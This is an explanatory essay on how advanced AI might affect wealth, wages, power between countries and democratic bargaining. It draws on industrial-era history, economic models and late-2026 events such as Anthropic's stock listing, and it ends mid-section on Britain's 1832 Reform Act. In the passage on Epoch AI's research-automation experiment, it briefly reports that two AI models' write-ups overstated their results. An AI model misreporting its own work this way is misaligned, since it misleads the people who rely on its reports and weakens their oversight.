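In December 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI. Its main federal policy was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

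Congress had passed none of the three major AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The European Union already had its AI Act, but it had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the original ones.

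If the European duties take effect on schedule, they will arrive sooner after wide use than any law in the table except the Factory Act. But they and the American bills are mainly about safety and individual rights. They resemble factory inspection more than the Wagner Act or a progressive income tax, and even if they worked perfectly, the ownership of AI could become as concentrated as before. Strict licensing might even protect the leading companies from newcomers, as trucking permits once protected railroads.

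A year's delay may do more harm with AI because the technology changes more in that time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, it would fall by three-quarters during the 16-month postponement in Europe. By comparison, it took more than half a century, from Newcomen to Watt, to cut steam engines' coal use by a little over half. A law that takes fifteen years to write and enforce could easily end up covering AI products and companies that no longer matter.

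The social damage from a delay in passing laws depends more on how quickly firms adopt AI than on how quickly AI improves, and according to the diffusion view, adoption will remain much slower than improvement. Laws passed too early can also fix the wrong problem. More worryingly, delay could make a law harder to pass. If Dorr and Shin are right that rich elites can block taxes when they have enough resources, a few years of very fast growth in AI fortunes could do more political harm than decades of slower growth did in the railroad era.

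Unlike in 1910, governments already have income taxes, competition authorities and detailed financial records, so they could tax AI profits more heavily without building a new system. In 1917, Canada went from rejecting an income tax to proposing one in only three months, but it did so under the pressure of war and conscription. AI has so far produced no comparable pressure to tax its owners.

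## Power between countries: who gained from steam, rail and electricity

While taxes, unions and schools were narrowing the gaps inside industrial countries, the gap between those countries and the rest of the world kept growing. Average income in Western countries (a group that here includes Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Manufacturing moved too. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated these shares of world output in 1982, and the early ones are rough:

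| | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4% | 20% | 19% |
| United States | 1% | 7% | 24% |
| Germany | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Japan | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| China | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| India | 20% | 9% | 2% |

Much of the fall in China's and India's shares came from the growth of factories elsewhere, but cheap British cloth also ruined many Indian spinners and weavers.

### How steam made empires cheaper

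Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914, counting their former colonies. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argued that new technology helps explain the speed of this expansion. European states had often wanted more territory before, but conquering it had cost too much.

Sailing warships could dominate a coast, but navies could rarely fight their way up a river until they had steamboats. In 1842, during the First Opium War, British steamers towed warships up the Yangtze to the point where the Grand Canal crosses it. This cut off grain shipments to Beijing, and China soon accepted Britain's terms. Railways gave armies similar reach on land. In 1897 a British-led army invading Sudan built a line across the desert to avoid a stretch of the Nile that boats could not easily pass. At Omdurman the next year, the army killed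 about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers with modern guns and lost fewer than 50 of its own.

The same technologies made colonies easier to rule. A letter from Britain to India took five to eight months in the 1830s, but by the 1870s a telegram could arrive in hours. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British extended the railways partly so that a small garrison could quickly reach unrest anywhere.

Europeans needed more than steam to conquer colonies. Headrick also stresses quinine, which protected Europeans from malaria, and fast-loading rifles. Non-European countries sometimes acquired modern technology too. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and Japan destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905 with battleships it had bought from Britain. Both countries still had independent governments that could raise the money to buy weapons, an option that colonies usually lacked.

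### Who gained from the trade boom

Steamships also carried goods, and world trade grew greatly after 1870. It is hard to tell whether trade makes countries rich, because rich countries trade more anyway. *The wind of change* (Pascali 2017) uses wind patterns to get around this problem.

Because winds in the North Atlantic blow clockwise, a fast sailing ship needed about as long for a round trip from Lisbon to Cape Verde as for one from Lisbon to Salvador in Brazil, which is much farther away. A steamship could make the Cape Verde trip in half the time of the Brazilian one. Steam therefore cut travel times much more between some pairs of countries than others, for reasons unrelated to their economies.

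Pascali's 2014 draft of *The Wind of Change* calculates travel times for about 16,000 pairs of countries. The average voyage fell from 998 hours by sail to 391 by steam through the Suez Canal. Until 1860, travel times by sail predicted which countries traded with each other. After 1870, only travel times by steam did. The draft then estimates how much of the growth in trade per person between 1860 and 1900 came from steamships, measuring growth in logarithms:

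share due to steamships = (cut in travel time × response of trade) ÷ growth of trade = (0.5 × 1.28) ÷ 1.20 = 53%

The published article also attributes at least half of the boom to steamships, according to Marginal Revolution (2017), an economics blog. Some earlier studies found almost no effect, but they measured freight prices, which, unlike travel times, depended on demand and shipping cartels as well as technology.

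The extra trade did not help most countries, at least at first. *Globalisation and economic development* (Pascali 2017), a summary of the research, reports that the average short-run effect across 36 countries was lower income per person and a smaller share of people in cities. The countries that gained had strong limits on their rulers, such as an independent legislature. Pascali's explanation is that industry often requires investments useful to only one customer. A workshop that buys special equipment to supply one railway needs to trust that the railway will honor the contract and that the government won't seize the equipment. Where people lacked that trust, cheaper shipping pushed the economy toward exporting crops and minerals.

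The direction of this result is more plausible than its size. In the 2014 draft's estimates, doubling the trade of a country with weak limits on its ruler would lower its population density by about 86 percent, which is hard to believe. The draft also predicts a country's institutions from the death rates of early European settlers, and the resulting estimates fall short of the usual statistical standard for reliability. About half of the countries with data on institutions were colonies in 1860, so some of the apparent effect of bad domestic institutions may be the effect of foreign rule, which steam had made cheaper.

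### Technologies arrive sooner but spread less deeply

A poor country can get its first tractors only ten years after a rich one and still plow most of its fields with oxen fifty years later. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separately measures the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The intensity of use is how much the country eventually uses it, after allowing for the country's income.

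| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The delay before countries adopted new technologies shrank everywhere, and it shrank fastest in poor countries, but the gap in how intensively countries used those technologies grew. Comin and Mestieri's model of economic growth, which includes both trends, reproduces about 75 percent of the increase in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Late adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth.

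The estimates rely on the shape of each country's adoption curve, and only 65 percent of the curves gave plausible and precise results. The model does not explain why use stayed shallow. In 2014 slides on the same research, Comin and Mestieri suggest that people learn to use a technology productively mainly by using it, so countries that start with little use also learn little, which keeps their use low.

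More recent technologies may be breaking the pattern. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to mobile networks and renewable energy. It finds that the intensity of 4G networks in developing countries is 135 percent of the level in advanced ones, but it measures 4G by how many people live within range of a signal, not by how many use it. For the internet, intensity in developing countries is only 44 percent of the level in advanced ones.

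### Did great powers rise by inventing or by spreading?

Trade and conquest help explain how industrial countries pulled away from the rest, but not why the lead passed from one industrial country to another. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the lead goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if others invented it. This requires many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant scientists. Ding disagrees with an older theory that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry of its time. He told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was explaining how technology contributed to Britain's rise, not offering a complete explanation of it.

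Britain is a weak test of Ding's theory. According to the review essays in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Ding credits British trade associations with supporting a large class of engineers and connecting them with scientists and entrepreneurs. But Britain also dominated cotton, the leading industry of the period, so both theories predict its success. Steam was still concentrated in a few British industries in 1870, so Ding's argument works better for machinery in general than for steam.

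Germany and the United States are a better test, because they had different strengths. Germany had the world's best chemists, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. American firms spread basic chemical processes and machine tools (machines that shape metal parts) across many industries, and the United States became the larger industrial power. Electricity cannot explain its early lead, since American factories had barely begun to use electric motors by 1900. Machine tools might explain it, but the United States also had more people than Germany, a huge domestic market and abundant coal and iron.

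Japan provides Ding's best evidence. In the 1980s it led in consumer electronics and several related industries, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and computers spread faster through the American economy. Ding and Dafoe calculate in *Engines of power* that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005. This counts against the idea that leading the newest industries is enough to overtake a rival. It is weaker evidence that slow diffusion held Japan back, because Japanese property and share prices also crashed in the early 1990s. In the same set of reviews, David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up. It had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the output per person to match the American economy.

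The reviewers also object that the theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Daniel Drezner points out that a government cannot use it without knowing which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which schools and training systems should work before he looks at which countries succeeded. These are fair criticisms of the theory as a guide to policy, though AI's rapid adoption makes Drezner's less of a problem today.

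Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. His theory implies that counting leading AI laboratories is a poor way to predict which country will gain most. But the theory assumes that countries need many skilled people to adopt a technology. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems can do the work of the engineers who install them, a country with few engineers would be at less of a disadvantage, and access to chips and electricity might matter more.

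### Electricity and armies

Electricity's effects on war were much broader, and less dramatic, than the death rays magazines predicted around 1900. Ding and Dafoe describe searchlights, telephones, radio, and electrical systems for aiming and firing naval guns. Electric power also let factories mass-produce weapons. These changes took decades. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years, partly because senior officers feared losing authority over their own ships.

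Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies favor armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills could earn about $100. No army could develop electrical technology alone while private companies paid so much more to people who understood it.

Russia's army tried to adopt electrical technology by training scientists, subsidizing companies and building advanced electric mines, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported many essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed orders that the Russians sent by radio, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

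Russia's general poverty might explain this failure, so Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, a narrower technology. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which suggests that broad technologies depend more on civilian industry than narrow ones do. The comparison is useful, but Russian submarines also relied on diesel-electric engines from Germany, and the study examines only one pair of countries in detail.

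Cheap civilian technology therefore does not automatically reduce the gap between strong and weak armies. Although any country could buy a dynamo, few could electrify an army. Ding and Dafoe expect something similar with AI and suggest that, if it follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date looks late now that businesses are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity, but armies may adopt it more slowly than businesses.

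### Would AI end catch-up growth?

Low wages give poor countries one large economic advantage. Suppose a clothing company can put a sewing machine in a country where the operator earns $30,000 a year, or in one where an equally fast operator earns $3,000. It has good reason to choose the poorer country, whose workers then become more productive and eventually better paid. If a robot replaces the operator, the difference in wages no longer matters, and the company might as well build the factory near its customers.

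*Capital in the 22nd Century* uses this argument to predict that full automation would slow or end catch-up growth. Countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. If people in one country owned ten times as much capital as people in another, and both saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, the first country would stay ten times as rich. The paper credits the argument to a 2021 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

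Natural resources would help only some countries. Trammell and Patel note that data centers are going to the Persian Gulf because of its oil, but they estimate that natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The argument is convincing if full automation happens, but it may exaggerate what poor countries would lose. Trammell and Patel say that the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. But the economists Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian found in 2021 that poor countries had been catching up on average only since the mid-1990s, and slowly. Cheap labor was available long before that, so it cannot have been enough on its own to make poor countries catch up. Still, a few decades of catch-up did a great deal of good, especially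 in Asia.

A more hopeful possibility is that AI will reach poor countries faster than factories did. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by only months. A clothing factory needs a port, reliable power and foreign investors, whereas a nurse in rural Kenya can get a second opinion on a diagnosis with only a phone and an internet connection, if someone else runs the model.

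Early figures on AI use resemble the older pattern, in which technologies arrived quickly but were not used intensively. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 percent in the "Global South", and that the gap was widening. These figures count occasional users, so they probably understate the gap in how intensively people use AI. Income and invention did not fully determine use, however. The estimate was 64 percent for the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent for the United States, where several of the leading models come from.

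Open-weight models are a good answer to the fear that poor countries will have no access to AI, but a weaker one to the argument about catch-up growth. While employers still need people, a cheap model could make workers in Kenya or Bangladesh more productive and help them sell more abroad. After full automation, the same model would still make many services cheaper, but those workers might have little left to sell. Voters in a rich country could at least try to tax the owners of the machines, while voters in Bangladesh could tax foreign AI companies' sales there but would have no power over most of those companies' wealth.

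## If AI replaces labor: what happens to wages and ownership

A clothing worker in Bangladesh and an accountant in Ohio both earn most of their income by working. If machines could do both jobs more cheaply, the effect on their incomes would depend on how easily capital can replace labor across the economy and on whether they owned any of the machines.

### How the elasticity divides income

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use capital in place of labor, determines how owners and workers divide income as capital accumulates. Someone with two hands gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two, so each new machine tends to earn less than the last. If the elasticity is below 1, earnings per machine fall so fast that capital's share of income shrinks, even though there are more machines. If it is above 1, capital's share grows. In a model with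 a constant elasticity, σ:

capital income ÷ labor income = c × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

The constant c depends on the technology. Suppose capital starts with one third of income, so the ratio on the left is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share to 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 1.58 and capital's share to 61 percent.

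| | Capital's share | Output per worker | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 5% | 143 | 204 | 20 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 33% | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| Elasticity of 2 | 61% | 296 | 172 | 544 |

Wages rise in every case. With an elasticity of 2, labor's share of income falls from 67 to 39 percent, but the wage still rises by 72 percent because output per worker almost triples. Owners gain far more than workers in this case.

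The table assumes that machines become more numerous without being able to do any new tasks. Wages can fall when that changes. If software can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $5, a human bookkeeper can't charge much more than that for the same work. To earn more, the bookkeeper needs some other kind of work to be in demand, and most of the handloom weavers had no such alternative.

### Why inequality might start to compound

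Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that the elasticity has been below 1 in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labor. They also point out that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labor rather than capital, which makes sense if the economy is short of labor.

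Trammell and Patel think full automation would raise the elasticity above 1, because robots that need no operators stay useful however many of them there are. It would be enough for every product to have a machine-made version that customers regard as a fairly close substitute, even if machines didn't do everything. Trammell and Patel allow that people might still work and that wages could even be very high, but they predict that almost all income would go to owners.

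Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would also rise to about 0.75.

But rich and poor households own different kinds of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and robots would not make an ordinary house in Kansas City more productive. They probably would make companies more productive, and the richest one percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 percent. The Gini coefficient for these shares is above 0.9, which makes Trammell and Patel's figure of 0.95 for income after full automation easier to understand. Their figure is for income before taxes and is a rough illustration rather than the output of a model.

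Unequal saving and unequal returns would then widen the gaps further. Suppose two families live entirely on their investments. One has $1 million, earns 10 percent a year and saves a fifth of its income. The other has $100 million, earns 12 percent because it can afford better advice, and saves four-fifths. The richer family starts with 100 times as much as the poorer one and has about 860 times as much after thirty years.

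Until now, wages have worked against the concentration of wealth. Poor families could save from their pay, and rich families' investments helped to raise that pay. Heirs also spent fortunes, and newcomers made their own. Trammell and Patel think full automation would remove the first two checks and weaken the others, since AI systems would replace human entrepreneurs and families could put their wealth in trusts that heirs cannot spend. The claim about wages follows from their assumptions, but the claim about families is more speculative because it requires some families to keep saving most of their income for generations.

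### What Anthropic's listing showed

The claim about unequal returns is easier to test now. Small savers can mostly invest only in public companies, but Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They think this happened because outsiders struggle to value a company whose main asset is secret technology, so the company raises money from large investors who can inspect the technology. They expect AI to continue the trend.

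Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock offering ever. Anthropic (2026) reports that buyers paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two largest corporate stakes from the final prospectus. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the founders' holdings. The other percentages below come from dividing the reported share counts.

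| Owner after the listing | Share of the company | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| Seven cofounders | About 12% | 50.1% |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 8% | Some |

Individual investors got only a small part of that 8 percent. In October, Anthropic was considering reserving up to 20 percent of the offering for them, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). The final figure was about 15 percent, according to unnamed sources in *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (Yicai, 2026). If that figure is right, individuals bought a little over 1 percent of the company at the offering price.

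They had also missed most of Anthropic's growth. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at around $1.1 trillion the day after the listing. Some of that increase was new money from investors, but the early investors still made large gains. The venture firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a stake worth about $7 billion.

Anthropic's shares rose 17.1 percent on the first day of trading. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) points out that this gain went to the institutions and favored individuals who had bought at $83. Anyone who bought when trading opened, at $111.50, had lost about a fifth of their money by the end of the next day.

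All this supports the claim that ordinary savers get in late, but it is weaker evidence that they will be shut out for good. *Anthropic“超级IPO* (CFi.CN, 2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied for shares got none, while the brokerage Robinhood said that every client who wanted shares got at least one. AI companies also need very large amounts of money. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next decade or so. Commitments this large give a company a strong reason to sell shares to the public, even if it would prefer to keep its technology private.

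Savers could also own part of Anthropic indirectly, through shares in Amazon and Google. This helps people who already own a lot of shares. At the offering price, the two companies' stakes in Anthropic were worth about $308 billion. If the poorer half of American households owned 1 percent of that, it would be about $46 per household.

Anthropic's employees gained much more. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the equity of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of more than $40 million each. The typical employee must have less than that, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

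*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reproduces a chart by the financier Steven Rattner in which Anthropic's founders and employees are worth $433 billion, slightly more than the poorest third of American households combined. The comparison is less informative than it sounds, because about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so even a modest fortune exceeds the combined wealth of tens of millions of people. The Federal Reserve figures that Herbst cites are better evidence of a trend. They show the top one percent's share of American wealth rising from 22.8 percent in 1989 to 32.5 percent in mid-2026, before the listing.

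In one respect, the listing shows that the old checks on inherited wealth still work. Seven people who founded a company in 2021 now have about $20 billion each, and they have made legally non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. In the world Trammell and Patel describe, nobody could make a fortune by starting a company, because the founders and employees would be machines that someone already owned.

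### Would people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that people will always have something to sell because people value things that come from other people. Listeners follow a podcast partly for the host's quirks, and he expects cheap AI art to make human art more valuable. He also points to farming, which employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later. The farmers' descendants found better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

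The farming example is good evidence that predictions of mass unemployment can fail because people don't imagine the new jobs. But former farmers moved into work that machines could not do, and full automation would by definition leave no such work. Thompson's better argument is that some services lose their value if a machine provides them. If people spent 30 percent of their incomes on such services, labor could keep about 30 percent of income however good the machines became.

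Even so, the money might not reach many workers. One podcaster can entertain ten million people, so a strong preference for human hosts could make a few thousand of them rich without changing anyone else's pay. Nursing, teaching small children and waiting tables would spread income more widely, because each worker can serve only a few people at a time. It is hard to know how much people would pay for a human nurse if a robot were safer and nearly free.

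Ben Thompson also asks whether inequality would matter if robots could satisfy every material need. That is a fair question about living standards, but people without capital would have their needs met only if they had some income or the owners provided for them. Thompson also doubts that people could keep control of such capable AI, or that today's property laws would survive it. If he is right, predictions about who would inherit the shares are irrelevant.

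Alternatively, AI may never become good at everything. Suppose a building project needs $5,000 of design work and $5,000 of supervision on site. If AI makes the design almost free, the project costs about $5,000, and nearly all of that goes to the supervisors. If the lower price doubles the number of projects, demand for supervisors doubles too. Trammell and Patel allow that labor's share could rise this way for a time. But the designers would have to retrain, and if many became supervisors, they would hold down supervisors' pay.

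### How far could labor's share fall?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, but denies that this is enough to drive labor's share of income to zero. Capital would also have to keep growing faster than labor without limit, and people invest in new machines only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting.

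If capital in the worked example is initially worth three years of output, it earns about 11 percent a year before depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital accumulates, though never below 3.7 percent. If investors need 8 percent to cover depreciation of 5 percent and a 3 percent reward for waiting, they stop adding capital once capital per worker has roughly tripled, so the tenfold increase in the table never happens. Capital's share settles at 46 percent.

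AI equipment might have to earn far more than 8 percent because it becomes obsolete so quickly. Albrecht suggests that it could plausibly depreciate by 30 percent a year, which would require a return of about 33 percent. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that the price of AI hardware of a given quality fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024, which is consistent with his estimate.

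The disagreement is largely about how productive machines could become without people. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times 5 percent, and a robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would easily earn more than 33 percent a year. Albrecht replies that returns would have to stay that high forever, despite limits on land and energy. He is probably right that something would eventually become scarce. But the income from scarce land would go to landowners, so this limit would do little to help workers.

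Albrecht also says labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. That seems too strong. If a robot's time costs $10 an hour and a person works half as fast, an employer could still pay that person $5 an hour. Whether anyone could live on that would depend on the price of food and housing by then.

The economist Pascual Restrepo developed a similar idea in a 2025 working paper on growth after full automation. In his model, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the less essential work. Their pay settles at the value of the compute needed to replace them. If that compute would be worth $30 an hour elsewhere, a person can earn about $30 an hour too. Pay does not have to collapse, but it stops rising as the economy grows. Once machines do 99 times as much work as people, labor's share of income is about 1 percent. Trammell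 and Patel could therefore be right about shares of income, and Ben Thompson could still be right that most people would be comfortable.

Albrecht also objects to the remedy. If savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax on returns rules out any investment that earns less than 10 percent before tax. Firms end up with less equipment per worker, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from spending their money instead of investing it.

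This is a good reason to be careful about taxing capital heavily while most people still depend on wages, but it becomes weaker once wages are a small part of income, because workers have less to lose and the government can give them the revenue. Luduvice and Pinheiro simulate paying everyone about $12,000 a year, funded by taxes on AI capital and consumption. Low-skill workers gain, high-skill workers and business owners lose, output shrinks, and falling prices no longer lead to growth in AI capital. At present, AI capital is too small for a tax on it alone to pay for much.

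### What the evidence shows so far

Luduvice and Pinheiro were also among the first to estimate the elasticity for AI itself. They treat AI hardware as a separate kind of capital, whose stock in the United States grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, adjusted for quality and inflation. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between this capital and a combination of skilled workers and ordinary equipment. If that estimate is right, AI has so far made skilled workers and their equipment more valuable rather than replacing them.

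An elasticity this close to 1 has only small effects on relative income, whether it is above or below 1. By the earlier formula, a tenfold increase in AI capital, relative to skilled workers and their equipment, would reduce AI's income relative to theirs by about a quarter. If the true elasticity were 1.1, AI's relative income would rise by about a quarter instead. The estimate leaves out low-skill workers' direct competition with AI, and it reflects how firms were using AI by 2024, when it could do much less. It is reasonable evidence that AI had not yet begun to replace skilled workers on a large scale, but not of what the elasticity will be once AI can do more of their work.

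Studies of AI's effects on workers have reached different results. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found the same year that firms tended to employ more people after adopting AI, even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours by the end of 2024.

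These results may be compatible. A firm that adopts AI could hire ten people while its competitors, having lost customers to it, cut fifteen jobs. Studies of adopting firms would then show growth even as employment in the whole occupation fell. Employers may also keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, which would hardly show up in total employment for several years. The decline among young workers is a plausible early sign of replacement, but one such result doesn't establish that replacement is happening across the economy. Luduvice and Pinheiro still described the evidence as mixed in September 2026.

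AI systems can complete much longer tasks than they could in early 2025. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025, has reached up to 27 hours for the best public models, and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass a full month of work before the end of 2027. But the tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check, and employers usually need workers who succeed more than half the time.

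AI research is an especially important test because automating it is one possible route to full automation. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the problem, even though they already knew about the method. People therefore still seemed necessary for coming up with good research ideas in late 2026, though this result comes from a single problem and could be out of date within months.

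## Why elites shared political power, and whether automation removes the reasons

To tax AI's owners after full automation, voters would still need political power, and whether they would keep it depends partly on why they have it. In 1830, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. By 1928 nearly every British adult could, and each group of new voters got the vote from a parliament it had not elected.

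### Why promises of money were not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Elites could have tried to calm people with money instead, so the theory has to explain why they gave up power:

1. A poor majority with votes would tax the rich, so elites prefer to keep power to themselves.
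2. Occasionally a depression or a lost war gives the poor a chance to revolt, and a revolution would cost elites far more than taxes would.
3. Elites can offer money, but they have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes, and the poor know this.
4. The vote is hard to take back, and voters can go on taxing the rich in quiet years.

Conclusion: elites extend the vote when the threat of revolt is serious but temporary.

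Suppose nine people in ten are workers who earn 50 a year, and the rest are rich and earn 550, so the average income is 100. The rich will hide their income if the tax rate goes above 40 percent. Under democracy, everyone pays 40 percent and receives an equal share of the revenue, which leaves each worker with 70. A revolution would give workers everything but destroy nearly half the economy, leaving each with 60. If the elite keeps power and pays workers only when they threaten to revolt, the yearly value of that arrangement to a worker is:

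value without the vote = 70 − 0.95 × (1 − *q*) × 20

Here *q* is the chance of a threat in any future year, 20 is what a worker loses in a year without payments, and 0.95 reflects that people prefer to have money sooner. If a threat arises in one year out of five, the arrangement is worth about 55. Workers would do better by revolting, so only giving them the vote can stop them. If a threat arises in four years out of five, the arrangement is worth about 66, and the elite can keep power by paying workers.

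Workers who can threaten the elite more often are therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain Germany before 1918, which would otherwise be hard to reconcile with their theory. Germany was a leading industrial country with Europe's largest socialist party. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but parliament could not appoint ministers. Otto von Bismarck's government offered workers social insurance instead of control of the government. Britain and France had weaker labor movements and became more democratic. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because nobody can measure *q* directly and a strong labor movement can now explain either why a country became democratic or why it didn't.

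The 2000 model also gives elites no way to repress a revolt, an option Acemoglu and Robinson added in a 2006 book. In the example, democracy costs each rich person 180 a year. If repression would cost each of them more than that in soldiers' pay and lost production, the rich do better by extending the vote.

### How industry changed the bargain

Industrialization altered most of the costs in this calculation.

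| What elites had to consider | Farming economy | Industrial economy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of heavy taxes or confiscation | High, since land cannot move and is easy to divide | Lower, since owners can invest elsewhere and a divided factory produces little |
| Benefit from public schools | Small | Larger, since employers needed workers who could read instructions |
| Workers' ability to organize | Low in scattered villages | Higher in crowded cities |
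| Damage from a strike | Mostly local | Could stop railroads, factories and power stations |
| Soldiers needed for a major war | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Millions |

The first two changes made democracy less frightening to elites, and the other three made refusing it more dangerous. Boix emphasizes the first kind. In his account, full democracy was impossible in early industrial Britain because workers were poor and would have demanded too much. It became possible when factories needed semi-skilled workers, whose rising wages moderated their demands.

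Acemoglu and Robinson think inequality had nearly the opposite effect, because it gave the poor more reason to revolt and so forced elites to share power. They point out that British income inequality seems to have peaked around 1870, between the voting reforms of 1867 and 1884, though the data are poor. If AI makes incomes much more unequal, Boix's theory predicts stronger resistance to democracy, while Acemoglu and Robinson's predicts more unrest, which helps the poor only if elites still fear it.

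### Did fear pass the Reform Act of 1832?

The most closely studied reform is Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats in Parliament to growing industrial cities and extended the vote to more property holders. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

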